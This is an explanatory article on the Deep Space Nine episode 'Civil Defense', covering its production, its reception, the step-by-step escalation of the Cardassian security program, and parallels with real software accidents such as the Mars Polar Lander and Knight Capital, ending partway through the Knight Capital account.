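# "Civil Defense": the Deep Space Nine episode in which an automated security program shuts out its own designer

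## What is "Civil Defense", and how was it made and received?

"Civil Defense" is an episode of the American television series *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* in which the crew of a space station accidentally set off an old security program while clearing computer files. The station's former rulers wrote the program to crush a revolt by forced labourers. It treats the crew as rebels and responds to each attempt to stop it with a harsher measure, eventually starting a countdown to the station's destruction. Gul Dukat, the officer who designed the program, comes aboard to bargain, but when he tries to leave, it cancels his codes and traps him too. Dukat and the crew together knock out the force fields, and the station's commander, Benjamin Sisko, reaches a control junction just in time to redirect the overloading reactor's energy harmlessly into the station's shields.

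"Civil Defense" is the seventh episode of the third season and first aired on 7 November 1994. Mike Krohn has the sole writing credit, and Reza Badiyi directed.

### The station and the people on it

Earlier *Star Trek* series followed a starship from planet to planet. *Deep Space Nine*, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Star Trek* entry points out, stays in one place, a station near the planet Bajor. The Cardassians, a militaristic people with their own empire, had occupied Bajor and subjugated its people for decades. When the series begins, they have just withdrawn and abandoned the station. Bajor's shaky new government has invited the Federation, the alliance of planets that includes Earth, to place a delegation there as a steadying influence and perhaps a first step towards membership. So the station belongs to Bajor, an officer of Starfleet (the Federation's fleet) commands it,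 and Bajorans and Starfleet people run it together.

The station's Cardassian name is Terok Nor. The fan encyclopaedia Memory Alpha dates its construction to 2346–2351 and says it was built to refine uridium, an ore from Bajor's surface, in temperatures of up to 55 °C. Bajoran forced labourers did the work. "Civil Defense" takes place in 2371, nearly three years after the handover. The station is still in poor repair, partly because the Cardassians wrecked what they could when they left, as SlashFilm's *An Underrated Star Trek* notes. The story starts in an old, still untouched ore-processing unit that the crew want to turn into a fuel refinery.

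These are the people who matter to what follows:

- Commander Benjamin Sisko (Avery Brooks) is the Starfleet officer in charge of the station.
- Jake Sisko (Cirroc Lofton), his teenage son, is serving a sort of apprenticeship with the chief engineer.
- Miles O'Brien (Colm Meaney) is that engineer, and has spent three years making Cardassian machinery work.
- Major Kira Nerys (Nana Visitor), a Bajoran who fought in the resistance, is Sisko's second-in-command and takes charge of Ops, the station's operations centre, while he is trapped elsewhere.
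- Lieutenant Jadzia Dax (Terry Farrell), the science officer, does most of the technical work in Ops.
- Dr Julian Bashir (Siddig El Fadil) is the station's doctor.
- Odo (Rene Auberjonois) is chief of security, a job he also held under the Cardassians.
- Quark (Armin Shimerman), who keeps the bar and is seldom quite honest, spends the crisis locked in Odo's office. He is a Ferengi, one of a people devoted to trade.
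- Garak (Andrew J. Robinson) is a Cardassian and a former spy who now lives on the station as a tailor.
- Gul Dukat (Marc Alaimo) governed Terok Nor during the occupation. "Gul" is a military rank.
- Legate Kell (Danny Goldring) was Dukat's superior, and appears only in a recording.

### How the episode was made

Krohn, who was not on the writing staff, pitched the story as a bottle show, an episode that saves money by staying on a series' existing sets. The staff also wanted a change of pace. "We wanted to do an action show," Ira Steven Behr, who led the writers, told Cinefantastique (1996), adding that it almost killed them.

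A tight schedule was part of the trouble. Robert Hewitt Wolfe, a writer and producer on the series, recalled that the staff had bought the story and kept assuring Krohn that it would not be among the season's first ten episodes. Then other material fell through. In Wolfe's account, which Darren Mooney quotes in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review of September 2014, the staff told Krohn he would have about six days to write. He worked out the plot in two days and delivered a draft in a week, and the episode went straight into pre-production. Wolfe called this "a really terrible thing" to have done to him. Krohn seems not to have resented it. He told Cinefantastique that the two days of plotting with the staff were the most fun he had had in years, and likened the group to astronauts strapped to the same rocket.

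The rewriting was less cheerful. TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes* page gives the staff's recollections, most of them from a printed companion to the series. The contest between crew and machine worked from the start, but according to Ronald D. Moore, another of the writers, they lacked a way "to make the jeopardy intriguing, to find the inner story". Nearly every writer on the staff took a turn at the script, and Michael Piller, who had co-created the series and had to approve it, rejected every draft. He rang Behr at eight o'clock one Monday morning to say, "I'm not buying any of it". Behr and Wolfe spent part of a weekend rewriting. Piller eventually approved a version, though Behr remembered the work after that as painful too. Behr still thought the result "terrific at the end", and singled out the material for Garak and Dukat and the way the cast was paired up. That may be the closest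 the staff came to Moore's inner story, because the sealed doors trap characters who dislike each other in the same room, and their quarrels add the emotion that the technical plot lacks.

David Livingston, a producer and director on the series, said with some sympathy that Badiyi had no time to prepare, according to Memory Alpha's *Civil Defense (episode)* article. It was Badiyi's first work on *Star Trek*, but he had directed television since the 1960s, including *Mission: Impossible*, and the producers brought him back for four more episodes. Mooney gives him much of the credit for the episode's success, particularly for dimming the lights on sets that were already dark, so that a station the audience had watched for two years looked strange again.

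Behr also wanted to make Dukat less friendly after "The Maquis", a two-part story in the second season that had shown him as something close to an ally. "We were making him a little too friendly," Behr said, and he did not want Dukat to become "the friendly neighborhood Cardassian". So in this episode Dukat strolls into a room where people are hiding from gunfire, orders tea, and offers to save two thousand lives in return for a Cardassian garrison on the station.

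### Reviews

Tim Lynch, a schoolteacher who reviewed the series online as it aired, gave the episode "a solid 9". He admired how gradually the danger grew, and thought the moment when Dukat falls into his own trap was one of the funniest *Star Trek* scenes in a long while. He complained that the story stops once the crew save the station, with no last scene between Dukat and anyone he had tried to blackmail. At least part of the reason was that, as Behr told Cinefantastique, the episode was running long and the staff had to cut "a terrific end-scene". The magazine's own reviewer liked the episode as a classic story of a computer run amok, found the comedy between Odo and Quark forced, and was pleased to see the insides of the station for once.

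Zack Handlen reviewed "Civil Defense" for The A.V. Club in September 2012, after the series had ended. He called it "a fine hour of television" and likened its construction to a comedy sketch, in which the crew's attempts to solve a small problem keep making it larger until they face catastrophe. Every turn follows from the premise that the Cardassian system is very efficient and very paranoid. Handlen regretted that Krohn never wrote for the series again, but after looking up the episode's history, he wondered whether Krohn had been a good fit.

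Keith DeCandido was harder on it. He had adored the episode in 1994, but gave it 6 out of 10 in Reactor's *Star Trek* rewatch (2013). His chief objection is that the story comes too late in the series. A forgotten file would have been believable in the first season, when the station was a mess, but by the third year O'Brien should have gone through the whole computer. He also couldn't accept that nobody had noticed the poison gas, since the episode establishes that the station's new owners had disabled other lethal Cardassian devices. Readers of his column replied that the station might synthesise the gas on demand, which is plausible, though the script does not settle it. DeCandido also thought that the scenes with Odo and Quark added nothing to the plot, that Sisko's party spent three acts getting out of a room they should have left in one scene, and that the climax was rote. He still enjoyed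 the crew's predicament, in which everything they do makes matters worse but they have to do it anyway.

Mooney agrees that "Civil Defense" would have made a spectacular first-season adventure, but he sees a case for running it later. Bashir remarks in the episode that he was "just finally starting to think of this place as home", and Kira reminds him who built it. That exchange would mean little before the characters and the audience had settled in. I find no critic who outright disputes the charge that the episode is implausible, but those who like it best tend to think this doesn't matter. In 2016, Vox included "Civil Defense" in a list of 25 possible starting points for *Star Trek* newcomers.

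In Ops, Dukat preens in front of Kira, and Garak mocks him for it, saying, "And you, a married man!" The scene is the first sign in the series that Dukat desires her, and the episode plays it as a joke. Nana Visitor, who played Kira, thought this was badly wrong. She would have liked Kira to say that only a few years earlier, Dukat could have had her if he wanted her, and she could have done nothing about it. Visitor called the scene "actually a horrifying moment" rather than a "cute" one, and said that Kira saw Dukat as Hitler. DeCandido made the same comparison himself. Handlen had liked the joke but granted Visitor's point. Later episodes treated Dukat's interest with much less humour.

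Visitor's complaint bears on the story's theme. Throughout the rest of the script, the occupation is shown to be still present in the station, but this scene lets the audience forget what it had meant for the one Bajoran in the room.

### What critics take it to be about

Most critics who look for a meaning in the episode find it in what an occupation leaves behind. Rory Doherty made the fullest case for this reading in a November 2022 essay for The Companion. He begins by criticizing reviewers who mark an episode down for breaking the logic of an invented galaxy. He thinks that asking why the gas is still there misses the metaphor, which is that the Cardassians have gone but the violence they built into the station goes on without them. He stresses that nothing has malfunctioned and no saboteur is at work, which sets the episode apart from the many *Star Trek* stories in which a ship endangers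 its crew. He also wonders whether Dukat hid the program on purpose, as leverage for after the withdrawal. That seems unlikely, because Dukat's recorded warnings address Bajoran workers in revolt, and he says he came to the station only because his ship had picked up a distress call reporting a Bajoran rebellion there.

A later SlashFilm essay makes a similar argument with broader politics, that getting rid of fascism takes more than the fascists leaving. It compares the authoritarian movements of the 2020s to a hidden program that complacent people set off by accident. The comparison is loose, but it makes a moral out of the kind of carelessness behind DeCandido's main criticism, which is that the crew's failure to search the computer is a plot hole. Trek.fm's podcast episode *Civil Defense* makes the underlying point more modestly, saying that the characters live in "borrowed space" and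 can never be sure what is in it.

Mooney also compares the episode to *The X-Files*, the 1990s series about government conspiracies, and to a popular American fear that the country might turn into a police state overnight. Believers pointed to real military plans and exercises, such as Garden Plot and Rex 84, and to George H. W. Bush's use of the phrase "new world order" in a 1990 speech to Congress. In both "Civil Defense" and those theories, a comfortable home can become a prison without warning. Mooney himself qualifies the comparison with "arguably", and it fits only partly, because the conspiracy theorists feared their own government, while the danger on the station comes from a foreign power that has already left. The comparison is a reasonable explanation of why the premise might have appealed to viewers in 1994, but Mooney offers no evidence that the writers had it in mind.

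The writers described the episode more plainly. In recollections reproduced by TrekCore, it is a man-against-machine plot in search of some emotion, and Behr called it "a plot-driven cliffhanger" in Cinefantastique. The reading about occupation still holds up, since the occupation is part of the series' premise and any old Cardassian machine would bring it into the story. But these descriptions show that the writers' first concern was how the machine behaves. Lynch noticed this in his original review. He wrote that trouble could easily have come out of nowhere, as it often does in disaster stories, and praised the care taken to make the program sensible, "at least by Cardassian standards".

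## What does the program do at each step, and what sets it off?

As Lynch pointed out, the program's first steps are meant only to contain what looks like a minor problem. The Cardassians had a practical reason to want such a program, since the Bajorans on Terok Nor far outnumbered them, according to TrekCore's *Episode Trivia*. Guards alone might not have held the station if the workers had all risen together. The program could instead use doors, gas and finally the reactor.

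### From the file to the gas

Jake is deleting old Cardassian files from the computer in Ore Processing Unit Five so that O'Brien can install a new operating system. One file, which has no name or other identification, won't delete. Sisko has come to fetch them for dinner, so O'Brien decides to move the file to the main database in Ops and look at it in the morning. According to Tracy Hemenover's synopsis for TrekCore, the computer then reports an unauthorised entry and gives O'Brien five seconds to enter an access code. It rejects his code, and when he tries to shut it down, every door in the room slams closed.

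The computer announces a worker revolt in both Ops and the ore unit. Dukat appears on the screens in a recording, tells the "Bajoran workers" that they are valuable and that he wishes them no harm, and gives them eight minutes to return the unit to their supervisors. None of the three people in the unit is Bajoran. Dax tries to teleport them out with the transporter, but it requires a code that nobody in Ops has. Bashir quickly guesses that if the program is responding to a workers' revolt, it must be running as though the Cardassians still ruled the station, and is probably waiting for an emergency code.

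A second recording urges the workers to save their lives while they can. Sisko tells the computer that he leads the revolt and that he surrenders. In a recorded reply, Dukat says he is glad they have come to their senses, tells them to stay where they are until Cardassian security arrives, and promises that no one will harm them. Sisko guesses that the program will now wait for the guards to give the all-clear, but there are no guards, so he has gained only a little time. Dukat soon reappears and threatens to release neurocine, a gas lethal to both Bajorans and humans. Hemenover gives the new deadline as four minutes, but it is three in the speech as quoted in *Counter-insurgency program*, a fan encyclopaedia article, and Memory Alpha also gives three.

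Jake finds the way out, a pipe that once carried molten uridium to another part of the plant. The Cardassians never locked it because the molten metal would have stopped anyone from escaping through it. Jake is thin enough to crawl up it to an ore chute and open the chute's hatch from the inside. The program's outdated assumptions about the station help the crew here, since the metal stopped flowing when the occupation ended.

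During the workers' last two minutes, a recording of Dukat tells them that Terok Nor is a paradise compared with Bajor, where the other guls are less forgiving than he is, and that a few malcontents have probably misled them. When the time is up, he says he regrets that they were not reasonable and that their deaths will serve as an example. Mooney compares the Dukat of these recordings to a stern father with an unruly child, alternating between pleas and threats.

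Doherty wonders why Dukat recorded these messages when he could have spoken over an intercom. He suggests that the Cardassians routinely expected dissent and wanted to put it down with little effort. A later recording gives a more practical reason. In it, Dukat supposes that he is already dead or incapacitated, and the recordings let the program keep delivering his threats and offers without him.

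### From the lockdown to the weapon in Ops

Jake opens the hatch as the gas begins to seep in, and all three get out. The computer announces that workers have escaped and starts the station-wide program. Doors close, force fields block the doorways, and interference blocks the crew's communicators. Dukat now threatens to kill every Bajoran on the station unless they surrender immediately. This stage is presumably level one, since the next is level two, but nobody calls it that.

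In Ops, Kira shoots out a door control with her phaser, an energy pistol, and she and Bashir pry the door open but find a force field behind it. Dax supposes it is there to protect Ops from the rebels. Dax keeps trying to regain control of the computer until a small force field flashes on and burns her hands. The computer announces a breach of security in Ops and starts level two. Dukat says that in five minutes gas will enter the Habitat Ring, where the station's living quarters are. He tells the workers to think of their families and advises all Cardassians to leave the area. Kira realises that hundreds of people must be trapped in their quarters.

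Garak then walks in, using an old access code that opens the force fields only for him. The gas will travel through the life support system, and he says the only way to stop it is to destroy that system, which would leave the station with twelve hours of air. Kira fires at the life support console, and the computer reports that level two has been interrupted and starts level three.

In the level three recording, Dukat addresses "my fellow Cardassians" and tells them that Bajoran workers have taken the station, which will blow up unless the Cardassians regain control within two hours. He no longer offers to spare the workers if they surrender, as he did in earlier recordings. *Counter-insurgency program* gives two different triggers for level three, a breach of the force fields around Ops in one passage and Kira's shot in another. The computer's announcement refers to the interruption of level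 two, which shows that the shot was the trigger.

Garak can use any terminal to see what is going on, but he can't stop the program. Dax suggests rewriting his access code to match Dukat's command code. The computer would check the user's DNA, so she also has Kira disconnect the sensors in Ops. Before they can finish, the computer detects an unauthorised use of the command code and starts level four. A replicator, which normally makes food and drink, produces a weapon that fires around the room and vaporises a crew member as the others dive for cover. Garak realises that the weapon spares Cardassians only when he sees that it doesn't fire at Dukat, who has come aboard after picking up the program's distress call. Dukat looks around and guesses at once that someone has tried to copy his code.

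| What happened | What the program took it to mean | What the program did | Deadline it announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien moved the file, then gave a code that the computer rejected | Workers are revolting in the ore unit | Sealed the unit | Eight minutes to yield |
| Sisko surrendered | The rebels have given up | Waited for Cardassian guards to confirm it | None |
| No guards came | The rebels are still holding out | Released gas in the ore unit | Three minutes (four in Hemenover's synopsis) |
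| Sisko, O'Brien and Jake escaped | The revolt is spreading | Locked down the station | Surrender "immediately" |
| Dax tried to regain control of the computer | Rebels have breached security in Ops | Level two: prepared to gas the living quarters | Five minutes |
| Kira destroyed life support, leaving twelve hours of air | Rebels have taken the station | Level three: began the self-destruct countdown | Two hours |
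| Garak and Dax forged the command code | An impostor is giving orders | Level four: fired on non-Cardassians in Ops | None new; the countdown continued |

### A program with one hypothesis

The program's only available explanation is a revolt by Bajoran workers. It has no way to represent the possibility that the occupation is over. Rebels might well give a wrong code, run from gas, tamper with the computer, wreck the life support console and forge the commander's code, but so might anyone trying to survive the computer's lethal measures. These acts are therefore poor evidence of a revolt, yet the program treats each one as confirmation.

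More information would not have helped, because the program allows only for a revolt. The weapon in Ops can tell Cardassians from everyone else, so the station's sensors could presumably have shown that almost no Cardassians were left on board. A person might conclude that they had gone home, but under the program's assumptions it would mean that the rebels had killed their overseers or driven them out, which is roughly what Dukat supposes in his level-three recording.

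Surrender has the same limitation, because Sisko can't tell the computer that there is no revolt. He can only ease the threat by falsely claiming to lead one and then surrendering. The surrender lapses unless Cardassian guards confirm it. That was a sensible precaution during the occupation, since otherwise any rebel could have held off the gas by lying, as Sisko does. With the guards gone, nobody can confirm the surrender, so the program returns to the gas threat.

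The numbered levels begin only when someone breaks into the computer, stops the gas or impersonates Dukat, so Doherty overstates a little in writing that the program interprets the crew's every move as that of Bajoran rebels. When Dax tries the transporter, it only denies her access. Odo tries to override the program with his old Cardassian codes, and Garak tries several times to shut it down with his, but neither seems to raise the level. After their escape, Sisko, O'Brien and Jake ram a sealed door with an ore cart and later blow it open with raw uridium, and the computer announces nothing new. The program distinguishes serious acts of rebellion from trivial ones fairly well. It might have worked against a real revolt, and Lynch thought that at least the early levels could have been effective.

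### Did the crew have a choice?

An Honest Fangirl (2018), in *Star Trek Deep Space Nine*, enjoyed the crew's failed attempts because the characters act calmly and nobody makes a stupid decision. It is easy to agree that nobody is stupid, but DeCandido makes the stronger claim that the crew had to take every one of these steps, which is true of only some of them.

It fits the escape from the ore unit, where staying meant death within minutes. It also fits Kira's shot, because hundreds of people had less than five minutes to live and Garak knew of no other way to stop the gas. Even if Kira had known that her shot would start a two-hour countdown, firing would still have been the better choice.

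O'Brien had no urgent reason to move an unidentified file just before dinner. He could have left it and come back the next day with Odo or Garak, whose Cardassian codes still worked. Once the computer had given him five seconds, though, his own code was all he had. Sisko's surrender gained some time and did no harm.

Dax's attempt on the computer is harder to judge. In the recording, Dukat had just threatened to kill every Bajoran on board, and the program had already gassed the ore unit as threatened, so doing nothing would have been risky. But Dukat also demanded a surrender in that recording, and nobody in Ops tries one. Sisko's false surrender had gained a few minutes, and another might have lasted until Garak arrived. Garak could not have shut the program down, but the terminals accepted his code, so he might have found out what the program would do next before anyone triggered it. The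 crew didn't know he was coming, so this is easier to see in hindsight.

The crew also had an alternative to the forged code. They eventually bring down most of the force fields by overloading the power grid, which requires no code. Dax thinks of the overload, but Dukat suggests the equipment to use, and they might not have managed it without him. One reader of DeCandido's column asked why they didn't call Dukat sooner, since he was obviously the person who could stop the program. Before the lockdown, the trouble was confined to one room, and Kira was unlikely to ask the station's former ruler for a favour. After the lockdown, the interference would probably have blocked the call.

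### Why were the program and the gas still there?

DeCandido's complaint about the file is stronger than his complaint about the gas. O'Brien would not have faced the file that evening if someone had found it earlier. But if the station makes the gas on demand, as DeCandido's readers suggested, there were never any tanks for O'Brien to notice. One commenter suggested that the machinery that normally breaks down toxins in the air and water could run in reverse and produce them. He pointed out that most of the ingredients of real nerve gases would already be in the air, and that recycled waste could supply the rest. The episode gives this some support, because at level four the program makes a gun in a replicator that normally serves food and drink.

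It also weakens DeCandido's point that the new owners had already dealt with other lethal Cardassian devices. Those devices were emitters for containment fields that could kill, and the new owners had shut them down because the Bajorans preferred non-lethal security. An engineer can find an emitter and turn it off, but a gas that doesn't exist until the program orders it is much harder to find.

The file is harder to excuse. In the crew's defence, it turned up in a disused ore unit, and Jake was doing the kind of cleaning DeCandido wanted. But a program that can close doors all over the station, send gas through life support and overload the reactor must have had links to systems O'Brien had been repairing for nearly three years. The crew had also had a warning in "Babel", a first-season episode in which they accidentally set off a Bajoran biological weapon hidden on the station, and one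 might expect them to have searched everything after that. An Honest Fangirl jokes that defusing all the station's traps would mean a rough few weeks but be worth it in the long run. Mooney thought O'Brien might at least have installed some safeguards.

Doherty's reply about the metaphor and Mooney's about a crew grown complacent explain what the story gains from the oversight, but they don't make it more likely. The best excuse within the story is that there was little to notice. An engineer could have found a file with no name or description in an earlier search and left it for another day, as O'Brien was trying to do when the alarm went off.

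## Why can't the man who designed the program stop it?

After O'Brien sets off the alarm, the right code could still end the crisis in seconds. Several people on the station have Cardassian codes that the computer still accepts, but only Dukat's command code can stop the program, and he is away for most of the countdown. When he comes aboard, he puts off using the code until it no longer works.

### Who can do what

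Cardassian security clearances have their own numbering, separate from the program's four levels.

| Person | Code or clearance | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Kira | No valid Cardassian code | Nothing |
| Odo | Clearance level six | Try to override the program, without success |
| Quark | Says he has level seven | Unknown, since nobody uses it |
| Garak | Old access code | Pass through force fields and read any terminal, but change nothing |
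| Dukat | Command code | End the program, until he tries to leave |
| Legate Kell | A rule hidden in the program | Cancel Dukat's codes without being there |

When Bashir guesses that the computer is waiting for an emergency code, Kira replies that the Cardassians never bothered to give them one, which makes the omission sound careless. *Counter-insurgency program* makes it sound more deliberate, saying that Dukat buried the program deep in the main computer and did not mention it when he handed over the station. Both could be true, since Dukat could hardly have passed on the code without revealing what it was for, and the new owners didn't know to ask for it.

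They also left the old codes working. Garak finds it ironic that a Bajoran station is the only place in the galaxy that still recognises his code. In the later novel *Hollow Men*, Odo cancels Garak's access because it is a security risk.

Odo isn't sure that his own clearance is high enough. Hemenover's *Episode Synopsis* recounts that when Quark asks if he can help, Odo says he can't unless he has level nine clearance. Quark believes he has everything up to seven, one level more than Odo, the chief of security, and suggests an arrangement. Odo tells him to go away. Level seven probably wouldn't have helped, but Quark is the first person in the episode to treat a code as something to trade in an emergency.

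Garak jokes that he can't begin to fathom why Dukat never trusted him with the top codes. The two men loathe each other, and Dukat's father once trusted Garak and ended up on trial. Dukat had reason to fear Garak during the occupation and kept the codes from him, so three years later Garak can't help the people in Ops.

### Dukat's price

Dukat says he was patrolling the Demilitarized Zone, a buffer between Federation and Cardassian territory, when he received a distress signal from himself. The weapon in Ops does not target him, and he orders tea from the replicator that is producing the weapon. A cup takes the weapon's place, but the weapon returns as soon as Bashir tries to stand. The weapon also spares Garak, but Dukat tells him he would have made an exception if Garak had been on the station when he designed the program.

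Dukat then turns the weapon off so that Kira can follow him into his old office, now the commander's. DeCandido calls this a gesture of good faith, while in Memory Alpha's account he does it almost as an afterthought. Either way, Dukat can evidently switch off one of the program's measures without stopping the others, so he makes the room safe enough to bargain in and lets the countdown continue.

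Dukat demands a permanent Cardassian garrison in return for stopping the program, with troops he can send over from his ship at once. Kira says that neither Bajor nor the Federation would honour an agreement made under a death threat. Dukat doesn't expect them to like it, but he thinks they would find it very hard to remove his soldiers once they had arrived. Kira would also find it difficult to agree and break her word later, as Sisko did with his false surrender, because Dukat seems to want the troops aboard before he stops the program.

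Kira says she would destroy the station before giving it back. Doherty notes that this closely matches the Cardassians' own attitude, since they built a self-destruct into Terok Nor so that the Bajorans could never keep it. Her threat is also a sensible one to make to Dukat, who wants the station intact. He asks whether she would let two thousand people die because she doesn't like Cardassians. Neither gives way, and the episode never shows whether Kira would have held out.

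Dukat may have needed the garrison to strengthen his position at home. Lynch remembered that Dukat had been out of favour with Central Command, the Cardassian military leadership, in "The Maquis", and suspected that he was still less powerful than he pretended. Taking back Terok Nor would surely have helped him, though he never mentions his standing at home.

Dukat could have kept quiet about the program at the handover without planning to use it, and seen his chance only when the signal came. Doherty speculates instead that he left it behind as leverage, and Dukat's readiness to profit from the crisis fits that view. Doherty adds that Dukat would more likely have done this alone, out of a personal grievance over the station, than on orders from Central Command. But it would have been a poor plan, because it depended on somebody happening to disturb the right file, and nobody did for nearly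 three years.

### Kell's hidden rule

With thirty minutes left, Dukat tells Kira that he'll return to his ship while she thinks it over and come back in twenty-five. He calls for transport, but nothing happens, and a recording of his old superior, Kell, appears on the screens.

Dukat cannot stop the self-destruct sequence because the program has removed every failsafe and cancelled his personal codes. Nobody else can halt it either. In a message set to play if Dukat tried to abandon his post during the sequence, Kell calls the attempt an act of cowardice and advises him to "try to die like a Cardassian".

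Dukat tries his code anyway, and the computer rejects it. Garak laughs that even Dukat's own program has turned against him, but the program is still following its instructions. One of them came from Kell, who didn't trust Dukat and hid it from him. Doherty puts this down to "trademark Cardassian backstabbing".

Kell's rule is as outdated as the rest of the program. Dukat no longer has a post on Terok Nor to abandon. He is a visitor who plans to return before the deadline, but trying to leave during the countdown is enough to trigger the rule.

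### Three ways to lose an override

By the time Dukat arrives, only he can stop the program. That may not have been true during the occupation. *Counter-insurgency program* says that Dukat and his fellow officers could control it. In his level-three recording, Dukat supposes he is probably dead but still gives the Cardassians two hours to retake the station, which would make little sense if nobody else could have stopped the countdown. But the other officers left when the occupation ended. The only alternative anyone in Ops can think of is to forge Dukat's code, and the program responds by opening fire. If his ship had been out of range, nobody on the station could have ordered the program to stop.

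Dukat also has interests of his own. Jones and Rushing describe his manner as "in-it-only-for-me" in their podcast episode *Dukat's "Civil Defense"*. His code becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches, so he plans to return with five minutes left. Until he tries to leave, he believes that only other people are in danger. His override is therefore much less use to the crew than one held by somebody who would die with them.

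Kell does put Dukat in that position, but he takes away the code at the same moment. A rule against desertion made some sense, because a commander who could escape might give up a station he could have saved. Cancelling his code would also stop rebels from capturing him and forcing him to use it. But Kell made the destruction irreversible for everyone else too. Loyal Cardassians who retook Terok Nor after Dukat tried to leave would still have died, which defeats the purpose of giving them two hours. Kell could have refused Dukat transport and left his code working, or passed his authority to the next officer.

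Keeping the rule secret made things worse, because Dukat didn't learn of it until he had already broken it. If Kell had told him, Dukat would presumably have stayed in Ops to bargain, and he could still have ended the countdown when he saw that Kira wouldn't give in.

The damage seems to go beyond Dukat's own codes. Kell mentions only those, but DeCandido says that Kell's rule wiped out every security code, and in Memory Alpha's account Bashir says that nobody, not even a Cardassian, can now get past the force fields around Ops. Garak can no longer even walk through doors. Earlier in the countdown he might have been able to walk to the controls the crew will soon need, but nobody knew which ones they were.

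### The force field around Odo's office

Odo is a shapeshifter who can turn into liquid, so a locked door won't hold him. The program surrounds his office with a force field that runs through the walls, floor and ceiling. When the station's other force fields eventually fail, this one stays up because it is on a separate power system.

Quark wonders why anyone would go to so much trouble to keep people out of the security office. Odo says the force field is there to keep him in, and supposes the Cardassians considered their own security chief a security risk. Quark agrees and says the Cardassians knew Odo was an honourable man who would do the right thing whatever the circumstances, and now his integrity will get both him and Quark killed.

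DeCandido suggests that the field may simply keep prisoners from escaping. That would be reason enough to give a security office its own power supply, and the episode's only other explanation is Odo's guess. Still, his guess fits how the Cardassians treated each other. Dukat kept the top codes from Garak, and Kell prepared for Dukat to flee. If Odo is right, the same suspicion has kept him, the station's most dependable officer, shut in his office for the whole crisis.

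### How the crew save the station

Now that Dukat will die with everyone else, he starts to help. He explains that when the countdown ends, the computer will disengage the main fusion reactor's stabilisers and the reactor will overload. Someone could prevent this by disconnecting the laser fusion initiator, which supplies the energy to start the reaction. Dukat thinks this has to be done in the reactor room, but Dax knows of a control junction on Level 34. There are too many force fields on the way to disable them one at a time.

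Dax suggests overloading the power grid to bring all the force fields down at once. Dukat asks whether the emitters for the old lethal containment fields are still in place, and they are. DeCandido assumes the program couldn't control them because the new owners had switched them off. Dax and Dukat use the emitters to overload the grid, and the force fields go down everywhere except around Odo's office. The interference also clears, so Kira can finally contact Sisko, with ten minutes left.

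Sisko orders an evacuation and sets off for the junction with O'Brien and Jake. Wreckage blocks the way. According to Memory Alpha, the overload caused it. Sisko doubts there is still time to disconnect the initiator, and proposes sending the reactor's energy into the station's shields instead. He and O'Brien crawl into a burning maintenance conduit beside the corridor. An explosion knocks O'Brien out, and Jake, who has orders to stay behind, goes in and drags him to safety. Sisko reaches the junction alone and rearranges its data rods just before the reactor overloads, and the shields carry the energy out into space.

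Nobody has recovered the override, so the countdown reaches zero and the reactor overloads as Dukat designed it to, but Sisko has redirected the energy. Attempts to command the program had mostly failed, whether with O'Brien's code, Odo's, the forged one or finally Dukat's own. The crew did better when they worked on the station's machinery, as Kira had when she shot the life support console. They were lucky that the program, which could lock doors and overload a reactor, had no control over the emitters and did nothing to protect the junction. If Dukat had planned for either, the crew could not have saved the station.

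The rescue also left the station without life support, the power grid or the reactor. DeCandido was amused to see people strolling afterward along a well-lit Promenade, the station's main street. One of his readers suggested emergency lighting, which would explain the lamps but not how people could walk around without life support.

According to *Counter-insurgency program*, the program shut down after the overload. The episode never shows anyone deleting it, and in the video game *The Fallen* it is reactivated to help a Cardassian scientist escape the station.

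## How well does the story fit real automated systems and AI?

In his essay for The Companion, Doherty wrote that the station's computer is "operating exactly as programmed". Investigators of real software accidents often reach the same conclusion.

Gregory Touhill, a retired US Air Force general who became the federal government's first chief information security officer, has used the station's Cardassian code as a lesson in knowing where software comes from. The crew already knew who had written the code, but they had no list of what it contained.

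Doherty and Touhill both had the series in mind. The engineers, regulators and computer scientists discussed below don't mention it, so the comparisons between their work and the episode are this report's interpretations.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, has worked on the safety of complex systems for about forty years. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She means that the software did what its designers specified, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. She has seen hundreds of software-related accidents and recalls none in which the requirements were correct, complete and safe but the programmers implemented them badly.

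*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as one example of an accident caused by the way parts of a system interact. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software's designers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. Both the legs and the software met their requirements, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

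Leveson explains that anything that controls a process, whether a pilot or a computer, needs a model of the process's current state. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong and the controller does something that would have suited a different situation. An air defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one may follow its procedures perfectly and shoot the aircraft down. The counter-insurgency program makes the same kind of mistake, but its model contains only one situation, a revolt by Bajoran workers.

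Reused software is especially prone to this. Leveson's column mentions a guidance system that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. She also compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall, where it is just as reliable but more dangerous. Terok Nor's program likewise stayed the same while the station changed hands. Even a thorough test would not have revealed the problem, because testing can only compare software with its requirements. If the Cardassians had staged a mock revolt, the program would presumably have passed.

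Leveson wants manufacturers to tell their customers what operating conditions they assumed when they designed a system. Dukat told the station's new owners nothing, and a single sentence at the handover about the assumptions built into the program would have helped O'Brien more than years of careful maintenance.

Her account fits the episode less well on motive. The lander's engineers wanted it to land safely, whereas Dukat wanted a program that could gas people, so its requirements were deliberately unsafe for the Bajorans from the start. The requirements contained an oversight only from the Cardassians' point of view, because nobody had specified what the program should do after the Cardassians left.

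### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the loss and published a detailed account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

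In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

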